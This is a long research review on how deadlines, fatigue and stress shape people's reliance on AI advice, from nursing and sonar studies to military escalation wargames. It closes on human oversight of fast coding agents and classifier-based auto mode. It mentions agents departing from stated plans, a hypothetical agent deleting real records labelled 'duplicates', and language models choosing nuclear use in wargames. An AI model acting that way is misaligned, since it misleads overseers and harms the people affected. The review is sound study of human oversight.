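A nursing study that reports no deadline shows how much harm wrong advice can do. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

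The participants saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results with no AI help, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both. The researchers chose cases on which the AI did well, moderately or badly. They call this approach Joint Activity Testing because it measures how people and a machine perform together.

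Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% makes sense if performance is the gap between people's concern for emergencies and their concern for other patients. A 100% fall would close the gap, and a larger one would mean that people worried more about the non-emergency patients. This fits the researchers' report that participants consistently confused emergencies with non-emergencies in routine cases that people without AI handled easily.

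An average of these figures can hide the problem. At the midpoint of each range, a strongly accurate prediction improves performance by 60% and a strongly misleading one reduces it by 108%. If a hospital saw only these two kinds of prediction, the AI would improve average performance as long as fewer than about 36% were misleading. That average would include many patients whom nurses could have assessed correctly by themselves.

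Morey and colleagues' analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. The researchers do not think participants were lazy or had consciously handed the decision to the AI. The annotations did little to help, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Participants therefore had contrary evidence in front of them and did not use it, which is closer to rigidity than giving advice a high average weight.

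In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The participants in both studies were mostly or entirely students, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Practising clinicians might therefore resist bad advice better, although Morey and colleagues argue that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

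### Advice that informs and advice that triggers

People can give the same answer whether they treat advice as one more opinion while examining the evidence or let it settle the decision. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, tried to distinguish these two uses of advice in a simulated air-traffic task. People judged whether aircraft were in conflict, with help from an aid that was right either 75% or 95% of the time.

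Loft fitted a model in which evidence for each possible answer builds up until one answer has enough. For example, if an answer needs 100 points and the aircraft display supplies 10 points a second, an unaided person decides after ten seconds. If the aid's advice directly adds another 10 points a second, the person decides after five seconds, with 50 points from the display and 50 from the advice.

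People mostly treated the 75% reliable aid as an advisor and did not count its advice directly as evidence. With the 95% reliable aid, they did count the advice directly, and those who trusted the aid more did so to a greater extent. Both aids made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects were larger with the more reliable aid, so its failures are more dangerous, though rarer.

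In Loft's experiment, people who reached the right answer despite wrong advice took longer than people who reached it without an aid. The experiment varied the aid's reliability, not the deadline, but the result suggests how a deadline could do harm. If resisting wrong advice takes extra time, a short deadline will prevent some people from correctly rejecting it. It would prevent fewer people from agreeing with the machine, because those decisions are quicker.

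People can now hand AI tools whole stretches of work as well as single judgments. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. The researchers used a language model to estimate, from screen and keystroke recordings, how many steps each person would have needed without AI. The score is the share of those steps that AI saved, so a task that would take 20 steps alone and takes 11 with AI scores 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45.

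The average score was 0.45 for developers given one hour and 0.31 for those given four. Hurried developers reused the AI's output more directly and had fewer exchanges with it. The researchers ran the experiment mainly to test their measure, and they expected higher scores under time pressure. A four-hour limit may also leave people time to do unnecessary work by hand. Still, the result extends the evidence from split-second judgments to an hour of work with modern tools.

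Developers with higher scores generally understood their finished programs less well. This matters for oversight because someone who doesn't understand what an agent has built is less able to notice when it goes wrong. Some developers, however, relied heavily on AI and still understood their programs, apparently because they had used it to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. Padmakumar and colleagues consider this kind of reliance appropriate.

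### When is it sensible to lean on the machine?

A deadline usually harms a person's judgment more than a machine's output, because the machine can finish its analysis well within the limit. It then makes sense to rely more on the machine, if it is more accurate than a hurried person on the kind of case at hand. Its overall record alone doesn't establish this. The nursing algorithm did poorly on some patients whom nurses found easy, and a nurse who deferred to it on those patients because it did well on others would have been mistaken.

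Greater reliance becomes rigidity when people follow the machine despite evidence they had time to use. The overseer with two minutes cannot read six screens, so it is reasonable to accept the AI's assessment on points that would take too long to check. But two minutes is enough to check the record count. If the count shows that distinct customers are disappearing and the overseer still lets the agent continue because the records are labeled "duplicates" on the screen, the deadline does not justify that decision.

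Sometimes there is no time for a useful check. The overseer can then accept the machine's assessment without accepting its recommendation. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time when it calls deletions harmless. Letting the agent continue then has a 5% chance of permanently losing the records. If that loss would be more than 20 times as bad as a pause, the overseer should pause the agent, even while believing the AI is probably right.

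## Do stressed or tired people check machine advice less?

A deadline limits how much an overseer can check. Stress or fatigue might also stop them from checking things they have time for. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the usual expectation that people are least likely to catch a machine's error when the machine has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks at once at the end of a shift.

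In the most relevant experiment, sleep-deprived people supervising a system checked the machine's advice more, but they were not under threat. Experiments that induced acute stress gave people AI advice but no system to supervise, and their published results do not show what evidence people looked at.

### How researchers measure checking

*The Impact of Degree of Automation and System Experience* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a simulation that directly records how participants check an automated aid's diagnoses. Each participant supervises a space capsule's life-support system, which normally controls oxygen, pressure and other conditions automatically. When a part such as a valve fails, an alarm comes on and the aid displays a diagnosis. The participant then orders a repair, and a wrong order leaves the fault in place. Each reading that could confirm or contradict the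 diagnosis stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds.

For most faults, two to four readings are enough to verify the diagnosis. Researchers measure checking mainly by the share of those readings that the participant opens between the alarm and the first repair order. Someone who opens two of three necessary readings scores 67%. Researchers also time this interval, but a long interval can reflect either careful checking or slow work.

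Researchers test whether checking makes a difference by having the aid give a wrong diagnosis after a long run of correct ones. A participant who orders the repair that diagnosis calls for has made a commission error. Researchers get only one clean test per person, because people who have seen the aid fail tend to check it more.

In earlier experiments with this simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Most of them had skipped some of the necessary readings, and only a minority of the people who opened every reading made the error. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may make it by skipping the contradictory reading, by seeing it and deciding to believe the aid anyway, or by opening it without taking it in, but counting clicks detects only the skipped readings.

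### After 20 hours awake

In 2011, the same three researchers used the simulation to compare rested and tired people. They trained 32 engineering students, who all passed a test on the task. Half of the students had an aid that only gave a diagnosis, and half had one that also carried out the whole repair once they confirmed it. The researchers told everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

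Each student completed two four-hour sessions a week apart. One started at 10 a.m. and the other at 4 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half the students did the daytime session first. They had the aid only for the middle three-fifths of each session. The aid made its only mistake in the second session, after 36 correct diagnoses, so 16 students encountered the mistake by day and 16 at night.

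| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Average sleepiness (1 to 7) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Slowness alone could explain the extra three seconds, but it would not make students open more readings. If sleep loss had no effect on commission errors, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to one about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that tired students made fewer of these errors, although groups of 16 are too small to estimate the size of the difference.

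A few people checked much less than the rest, which may help explain the difference in errors even though average checking differed by only five percentage points. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day had opened 76% of the necessary readings with the aid, and they checked less as the session went on. They opened only 62% of the necessary readings for the fault with the wrong diagnosis, while the nine who caught the mistake opened all of them. At night, checking stayed high throughout.

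The rested students, rather than the tired ones, accepted the aid's answer out of habit. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people under strain fall back on what they have practised. However, the students had practised with only 36 correct diagnoses, far fewer than the thousand that an overseer might accept at work.

### What tired participants gave up

As side tasks, the students also had to click an icon whenever it appeared, to confirm a communication link, and record the carbon dioxide level every minute. At night, when they were short of sleep, they were slower to click the icon, and they became slower as the session went on, even with the aid. Their carbon dioxide records showed no clear difference between day and night. They also rated the work as taking more effort at night.

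Another drawback appeared when the researchers took the aid away for the last part of the session. Students whose aid had been carrying out repairs were considerably slower to identify faults at night than by day, but those whose aid had only given a diagnosis did not show this slowing. While the aid was available, students whose aid carried out repairs identified faults as quickly at night as by day, whereas the others were slower at night at first. Automating more of the work may therefore protect a tired person's performance until the automation stops. The statistical evidence for this contrast is borderline (p = 0.05).

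The researchers explain these results with the psychologist Robert Hockey's model of compensatory control. In this model, when stress or fatigue threatens people's performance, they put more effort into their most important goal and neglect the others. Their main task then looks normal, but the work feels harder and their less important goals suffer. A manager who monitors only an overseer's main decisions could miss the strain.

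But the model doesn't clearly predict that tired people will check more. In earlier research with similar simulations, people who had lost a night's sleep still diagnosed faults well but used less demanding ways of gathering information. The researchers had therefore thought that tired students might save effort by accepting the aid's diagnoses. When the tired students instead checked more, the researchers proposed that they had put in extra effort to avoid errors. Since the model could have explained either result, the experiment supports it only weakly.

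The researchers also suggest that the students may have checked more to stay awake. If so, the effect might disappear when people are busy. Or sleep loss may make people more cautious, as some studies of risk-taking have found.

If the compensatory account is right, tired people keep checking only when they treat it as part of the main task. The students had explicit instructions to check. Suppose the overseer watching an AI agent delete customer records believes the job is to prevent wrongful deletions. Late in the night shift, that overseer might still open the record count but be slow to notice a message about another agent. If the company judges overseers by how many agents they keep running, they might neglect the record count instead. Researchers could test this by paying some tired participants for correct repairs and others for fast ones.

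### Trained personnel after a night without sleep

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty military personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and completed four search sessions. In three of these, an automated system circled possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each one. They had experience of the task, but they faced no threat and reviewed recorded images rather than supervising a running system.

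Fatigue did not noticeably affect how well participants did their main task. They found 79% of the most important targets when alert, 81% after midnight and 78% the next morning. They accepted 27% of the system's wrong suggestions when alert, 21% after midnight and 23% the next morning. The data were about equally probable whether or not fatigue changed this acceptance rate, so the experiment does not settle the question, but it gives no sign that tired people accepted more wrong suggestions.

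The tired sessions always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from fatigue. Participants also finished faster, averaging 73 minutes in the final session, compared with 103 when alert. They might have become more efficient or searched less carefully. The experiment cannot show that the system protected them from fatigue, because they never worked without the system when tired. The system had not improved their detection when they were alert.

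Participants did get worse at judging their own accuracy. They rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated how well these ratings separated correct detections from false ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average score fell from 0.75 when participants were alert to 0.70 the next morning. Their confidence in correct detections hardly changed, but their confidence in false ones rose from 2.1 to 2.5.

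The navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a threat. An overseer might similarly rely on doubt to decide when to ask a colleague for a second opinion. If fatigue makes doubt a less reliable sign of error, the overseer may make as many good decisions as before but be worse at choosing which decisions need review.

### Acute stress and an AI partner

In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) tested whether acute stress makes people rely more on an AI when they have no deadline. Their 80 participants came from the US Naval Postgraduate School, and 75 were on active duty. About half went through a mock interview and an arithmetic test, and the rest did a non-stressful version. Cortisol and anxiety rose only in the first group.

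Participants then predicted the next number in a sequence, choosing from 1, 2 and 3. After each choice they saw an AI partner's answer and made a final decision. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but the researchers had told participants that both were right about 90% of the time. The researchers measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the AI's answer.

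The researchers had expected stress to increase reliance, but it had no significant overall effect. An effect appeared only when they analysed the 63 men separately. The researchers had told only some participants that they would earn 40 cents for each correct answer. Among the 31 men who hadn't been told, those under stress relied less on the reliable partner, a large difference of 0.81 standard deviations (p = 0.034). Stress made no difference among the men who had been told, and reliance on the unreliable partner varied little between groups.

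This result could easily be due to chance, because it comes from one subgroup among several comparisons. If it is real, stress made these men worse at using good advice. Participants disagreed with their partners on 56% of trials, which implies that they were right about half the time on their own, if their errors were independent of the AI's. When a participant disagreed with the reliable partner, the AI would then be right about nine times as often as the participant, so the stressed men who ignored it were probably rejecting correct answers.

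Knowing about the money may have helped stressed men tell the partners apart. Those who knew relied on the reliable partner 27 percentage points more than on the unreliable one, compared with 10 points for those who did not know. This fits the idea that people can compensate for stress when they have a reason to try. *Acute stress promotes effort mobilization for safety-related goals* (Pavlíčková, Gärtner and colleagues, 2024) supports a related claim with two experiments on 80 and 84 people. But McGuire and Bernkopf's participants had no readings to open, so the experiment measured whether stressed people follow advice, not whether they check it.

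### Trust changes without a change in behaviour

In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Yang, Zhu and Rau asked 36 people to imagine themselves in a mild, moderate or severe COVID-19 emergency. They then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy, and could switch to an AI's recommendation. Those who imagined the severe emergency trusted the AI less than those who imagined the mild one (3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.7). The study found no difference in how likely they were to follow its advice, but with only 12 people in each group, it could have missed one.

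When choosing supplies for a group, the high-stress participants accepted 55% of the AI's contrary recommendations, compared with 30% in the low-stress group. The difference was not statistically significant, but six people in the high-stress group said in interviews that they relied more on the AI when choosing for others. The choices had no correct answers, so following the AI was neither right nor wrong. The researchers acknowledge that reading a text and imagining an emergency was an inadequate way to induce stress.

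McGuire and Bernkopf found the opposite effect on trust: stressed participants reported more trust in both AI partners. But in both experiments, reported trust changed while overall reliance did not. The tired sonar searchers also reported less trust in the system without clearly changing how often they accepted its suggestions. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

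In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (2025), Smith, Bedoya and colleagues asked 263 untrained civilians about decisions on which casualties to treat first. Participants read the scenarios online and rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker. They trusted it more when it had made the same choice they had. Although the scenarios were emergencies, the researchers did not induce stress or measure checking, so the study cannot show whether stressed people check machine advice less.

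*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) provides some evidence that pressure makes people easier to mislead. In the study, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Everyone earned a bonus for correct answers, but in one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. This threat made people who were initially right less likely to stick to their answer when the AI disagreed. The drop was about 6% when the AI gave no explanation and 8% when it gave a written one.

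The researchers did not measure bodily stress, so the threat of losing money may have affected the workers through something other than stress. People are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so these workers had little independent evidence to check. They were more like an overseer who has only the machine's assessment than one who can look up the record count.

### From tired students to threatened professionals

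In the sleep-loss experiments, narrowing appeared mostly outside the main task. Tired people kept diagnosing faults and finding targets, but they responded more slowly to a side task or became worse at judging their own accuracy. For acute stress, it is still unclear whether narrowing starts in the main task or outside it. McGuire and Bernkopf set up eye tracking but reported no results from it, and the other experiments with AI advice did not report where people looked either.

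Neglecting things outside the main task can still be dangerous. An overseer might forget a plan to restart a backup once the alarm is over, or miss the first sign that a second agent has failed. In *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control*, McGuire and Gutzwiller (2025) point out that forgetting an intended action can be fatal in military operations, and that researchers have paid little attention to how stress affects this kind of memory.

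Sleep loss is an imperfect guide to the effects of threat. A tired person usually knows they are tired and has hours to adjust, whereas an alarm may give an overseer two minutes. Compensating also takes time, as the students' extra three seconds per fault may show. With effort, a stressed overseer can open every reading, but may still lack the working memory to compare them and so could miss a contradiction.

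Students are an imperfect substitute for professionals too. *Leading the Convoy* reports that military and civilian participants perceived the same simulated situation differently and made different decisions. The sonar experiment is somewhat reassuring because trained personnel also maintained their main task when tired. But they were not in danger, and nobody has repeated the planted-diagnosis test with experienced operators under threat.

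Such a test would need many more people than the 2011 experiment. Suppose 20% of calm operators follow a planted wrong diagnosis. Because each person provides only one clean result, researchers would need about 80 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% under stress.

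## Does decision support restrain escalation or hasten it?

An overseer who accepts a wrong assessment can often correct the mistake later, but not after firing a missile. A machine's influence therefore matters most when the overseer is deciding whether to escalate. Writers on military crises disagree about whether AI advice will make people escalate less or more. Most of the evidence comes from past accidents and from simulations in which people respond to a fictional crisis. The researchers did not set out to induce acute stress, though the simulations may have been tense. In many of the simulations, the AI was an enemy or a weapon rather than an adviser.

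### Why advice might calm a crisis

People may escalate because they know too little about what the other side is doing, or because they have more information than they can make sense of. Military commanders can have both problems at once. They have to combine changing reports about their own forces and the enemy's with the terrain, the weather and the politics of the conflict. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, accept that AI systems can make this picture clearer. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that algorithms should also help to deter war if they reduce rival states' uncertainty about each other, and criticizes writers on accidental escalation for often overlooking this.

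The British defence think tank RUSI expects the benefit to come earlier, during planning. Its *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* says AI could explore many possible crises and help leaders see where escalation tends to get out of control and where they could contain it. That would not give more time to an officer who has three minutes to decide. In emergency management, HSToday's *Predictive AI at the Tactical Edge* describes a graduate project on a simulated protest near critical infrastructure. It concludes that forecasts, maps and combined sensor data can improve awareness and the use of resources, but the project did not test whether commanders with these tools used less force.

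Probasco and colleagues also explain why better information can't remove all uncertainty. Someone who flips a fair coin thousands of times becomes very sure that heads comes up half the time, but still can't predict the next flip. An enemy's next movement is uncertain in a similar way. Decision support can tell a crew where an aircraft is and how fast it is climbing, but the crew mostly needs to know what the pilot intends.

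### Why it might hasten one

Rautenbach (2025) argues in *Play to prevent* that people's biases already favour aggression, and that AI could magnify them by leaving less time to decide or letting human skills decay. One of Rautenbach's examples is Lavender, a system that generated lists of targets for the Israeli military in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers reported that checking a target could take as little as 20 seconds, though Rautenbach cautions that their account is largely unverified.

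*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which sets out both sides, explains that having less time to decide makes people more likely to rely on quick intuition than on deliberate reasoning. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted the system more might not have considered that possibility.

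Decision support can also put a label on an ambiguous signal. A technical expert raised this problem in a nuclear crisis exercise run by Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*). People who treat an algorithm's output as confirmation, rather than as an idea they still have to check, may see nothing left to check. For example, a crew that sees an aircraft labeled "hostile" on a screen may never ask whether its radio is broken.

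A recommendation makes one action still easier to take, and it can do harm even if nobody fires a weapon. Tao describes in *AI-nuclear integration* how leaders who believe a false warning might put their nuclear forces on alert. The other country sees an unprovoked threat and puts its own forces on alert. The first country then takes this response as proof that the warning was correct.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that both arguments may be right at different times. When a technology is new, people tend to overestimate it and stop looking for its mistakes. Later it may improve faster than its reputation, and people then trust it too little. Militaries also have reason to be careful, because leaders want to keep control of how a conflict escalates. But the article acknowledges that the evidence needed for an empirical assessment is missing.

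### Patriot and Aegis

Real accidents provide some evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, two American air defence systems that work in much the same way. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. Operators of either system can identify each contact themselves, have the system pick out threats for them to engage, or let it fire automatically unless someone stops it.

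The Army preferred speed, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, partly because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgment. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Kahn and colleagues, crews learned from this combination to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

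During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the other, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, so the automatic mode does not fully explain what happened. That person could have refused but made a commission error. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission.

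The Navy gave people a larger role with Aegis than Patriot operators had. Several qualified sailors help identify a contact, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and training materials warn them that parts of the system can fail. Nevertheless, the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner that Aegis had correctly shown to be climbing. The Patriot operators, by contrast, escalated by accepting a wrong label.

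People can distrust a machine and still escalate. A Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, warned crews that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. It advised them to send as many aircraft as possible towards an unidentified contact. But if time was short and the correct signal did not come back, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy, despite the warning about the equipment.

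The comparison shows that organisations can build very different habits around similar technology, and that requiring a person's approval does not guarantee restraint. It can't show which approach causes fewer deaths, because that depends on how many contacts each service handled. If Patriot crews tracked 50,000 aircraft and wrongly shot down two, while Aegis crews tracked 10,000 and wrongly shot down one, the Army would have had more accidents but a lower error rate (one in 25,000 versus one in 10,000).

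The incidents also happened 15 years apart, in different wars and against different threats. Kahn and colleagues chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their comparison leaves out crews who rightly held fire. They also exclude the effects of stress, workload and time pressure from their study, so although they report that the Vincennes crew was under extreme stress, they cannot say whether a calmer crew would have read the display correctly.

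### An AI opponent makes professionals hesitate

Experiments can isolate causes that occur together in accidents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) tested how security and emergency professionals respond to different kinds of AI involvement in a crisis. The paper describes the participants as decision-makers from across the United States, but the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte works, reports a sample of almost 700 that also included people from Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia.

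In the simulation, a foreign government interfered in an election in the participant's country. One group learned that human hackers were responsible, another that the hackers had help from AI, and a third that a "strategic" AI program was orchestrating the whole attack. Whyte looked at how willing participants were to act, how much they doubted their own abilities and whether they asked for more intelligence.

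People who faced the strategic AI were more hesitant, doubted their training and asked for more information. The other two groups generally followed their training. Experience and education influenced how people dealt with the AI-assisted hackers, but made no difference when AI was in charge.

This is evidence of inhibition rather than panic. It also conflicts with the idea that threatened people take in less information, since the most unsettled group asked for more. It is harder to judge whether the hesitation was wise, because waiting can prevent a mistaken retaliation but can also give an attacker time to do more damage.

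The exception was a small group of participants who believed that AI could eventually replace their whole profession. They took risks and acted against their training, which Whyte considers the most worrying result. But they already held this belief before the study, so they may have differed from the other participants in other ways that made them more reckless.

The AI in this experiment was mainly a threat, so the results provide little evidence about AI advice. Another of Whyte's papers, "Bolts from the blue", is more relevant. According to the VCU Wilder School, it reports two large simulations in which military and policy professionals had no AI, AI as decision support, or an AI with the authority to make decisions. They again hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as people usually do in a crisis. The advice apparently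 did little to calm or hurry them, although it could still have changed how often they chose the most drastic option.

### What experts did in wargames

For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president as a fictional confrontation with China unfolded near Taiwan. Each team recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied how they described the weapon's accuracy (high or lower) and its crew's training (good or poor).

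Neither description had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. In the next stage, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia members, and the researchers varied whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo. China's intentions did affect the teams' recommendations, so the teams were paying attention to at least some of the evidence.

The lack of an effect from stated accuracy is weaker evidence than it would be if each expert had decided alone, because the experts made decisions in teams. If the researchers split the 48 teams evenly, they would probably have detected a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of teams taking an action. They would have detected a rise from 40% to 60% less than a third of the time. The game also tested whether people would use an AI weapon, not whether they would follow an AI's advice.

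CSIS ran two exercises in 2023 with 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years' experience in national security. They managed a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers, choosing three responses from a list of 24 that ranged from diplomacy to military action. Only some of them knew how advanced their rival's AI was. Knowing this made no significant difference to how players first responded to the crisis, and no player relied on military options alone. Those who didn't know used diplomacy more, because they wanted to overcome their uncertainty about the rival's AI. With only 29 players, CSIS could easily have missed a moderate effect. Here too, the AI was not advising anyone.

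Players in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise had AI decision support while acting as national security advisers in a crisis involving four fictional countries. They discounted the AI tools' output and had more confidence in human sources. They mostly accepted a tool for limiting casualties but were much more divided over one that analysed the risk of escalation. Some suggested that the escalation tool would be more useful if it offered ways to reduce that risk. Some were willing to test AI systems during the crisis but not to use them.

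This is some evidence against the fear that leaders will simply do what a machine recommends. But the players included AI researchers, who asked technical questions that policymakers might not have thought of. Wehsener and colleagues believe the results would probably have been very different if the players had been decision-makers who knew little about AI. No group played without the tools, so the exercise could not show whether the tools changed how far the players escalated.

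Rautenbach called in August 2025 for wargames that compare decisions made with and without AI support. No wargame published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured escalation this way. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) came close in subject, but the human players responded to the AI's moves rather than taking its advice. ChatGPT played Russia in a crisis over a drilling platform in Norwegian waters.

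Other researchers have had language models play against each other. In a study described in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of such games, though full-scale nuclear war was rare. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results, but the AI players in their first game avoided war. These results come from particular models, which developers soon replace. They also concern models in command, whereas a person who receives the same model's advice may reject it.

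### A recommended strike and 105 seconds to decide

Tao's undergraduate thesis is the most direct test of whether advice hastens escalation. In a survey experiment, 113 people read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, and participants had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

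One group had no AI. A second group saw assessments, supposedly from an AI, that were reasonable in all four practice crises. A third group saw assessments that included one obvious mistake. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| | Launched a strike | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
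| AI with no earlier mistake | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI with one earlier mistake | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages Tao reports and the total of 113 participants. They are small enough that a few participants could change the results considerably. The AI with a clean record raised the launch rate by 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 41 points. The data are good evidence that the advice increased launches, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

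Anchoring alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Across the experiment, people tended to launch once they put the risk above about 61%. Someone who would have estimated 20% from the indicators would reach only 43.5% by moving halfway to the AI's figure, and would need to move 87% of the way to reach 61%. Many of those who launched may therefore have adopted the AI's assessment almost completely, or followed its recommendation without forming their own estimate.

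Seeing the AI fail once seems to have removed the effect, so practice with planted failures looks promising. But seeing a failure might also make people reject correct warnings, which Tao did not test.

About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and all of them were answering a survey without the stakes of a real conflict. Every group had the same time limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether the time limit made the advice more influential. Tao also acknowledges that people might have followed a human adviser just as readily.

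### Calming advice remains untested

None of these studies shows that a machine's assessment reduces escalation driven by panic. Whyte's professionals became cautious because of an AI threat, not because AI advice reassured them. Wehsener's study had no comparison group. The Navy's earlier decision aid did not change how often teams warned or illuminated aircraft. Tao's experiment could not have shown a calming effect, because the AI was the source of the alarm in its decisive crisis.

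A test would need the reverse of that crisis, in which the indicators look frightening but the AI correctly assesses them as harmless. Researchers would also have to put some participants under acute stress, since frightened people may not be reassured by advice that would reassure them when calm. They could adapt both Whyte's simulations and Tao's survey for this.

The overseer watching an AI agent delete customer records is in the reversed situation, with a frightening alarm and a reassuring assessment. The assessment could prevent a needless shutdown if it is right, but lead to the loss of the company's records if it is wrong. A study of calming advice would therefore have to count how often people wrongly held back as well as how often they wrongly escalated. Suppose 10 out of every 100 alarms are real. If an aid always displayed "harmless" and overseers always believed it, they would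 avoid all 90 needless shutdowns but lose the records 10 times.

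## How well do people oversee fast-moving AI agents?

Most of an AI agent's requests arrive without an alarm to warn the overseer that something may be wrong, and a dangerous request can look much like the fifty safe ones before it. Researchers have begun to test whether people notice the difference. Unlike most of the earlier experiments, their studies cover oversight, but none put participants under stress, and few participants had a second AI advising them.

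### What an overseer does

Most of the evidence is about software developers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits before an agent starts, planning with it, watching it run, and reviewing its output. The developers rarely watched an agent run, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. When they did watch, they skimmed or relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Some found that correcting a straying agent did not get it back on track, so they stopped it and started again.

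When reviewing finished work, several developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This saves time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and an overseer who reads "remove duplicate records" in the plan still doesn't know which records the agent removed. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and Lee, 2026), a study of 19 experienced developers and public discussions on Reddit, found that people concentrate their effort on planning and hand part of the supervision to other agents.

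Most people who use agents still supervise one at a time. In an April 2026 survey of 1,100 people, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 69% of those using agents worked with a single one, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that during one week in June 2026, about two-thirds of outside users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI staff, only 11% kept to one agent, and 29% had five or more running together at some point.

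In the same data, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on one day in June. For the heaviest 1% of users, the daily total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running all day. These figures don't measure how long people spent supervising the agents, which could be far less.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding agents, most commonly three at once. The participants sometimes missed that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what. The researchers cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while an adult reads about 5.3. Three agents running continuously would therefore produce text roughly 19 to 26 times faster than one person could read it, so even an alert overseer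 would have to choose what to look at.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

The largest experiment on this kind of oversight comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Users could have the agent show a permission prompt before it ran a command, which they could then approve or refuse. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these prompts on most of its plans with "auto mode", in which a second AI system blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest proceed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind that decision.

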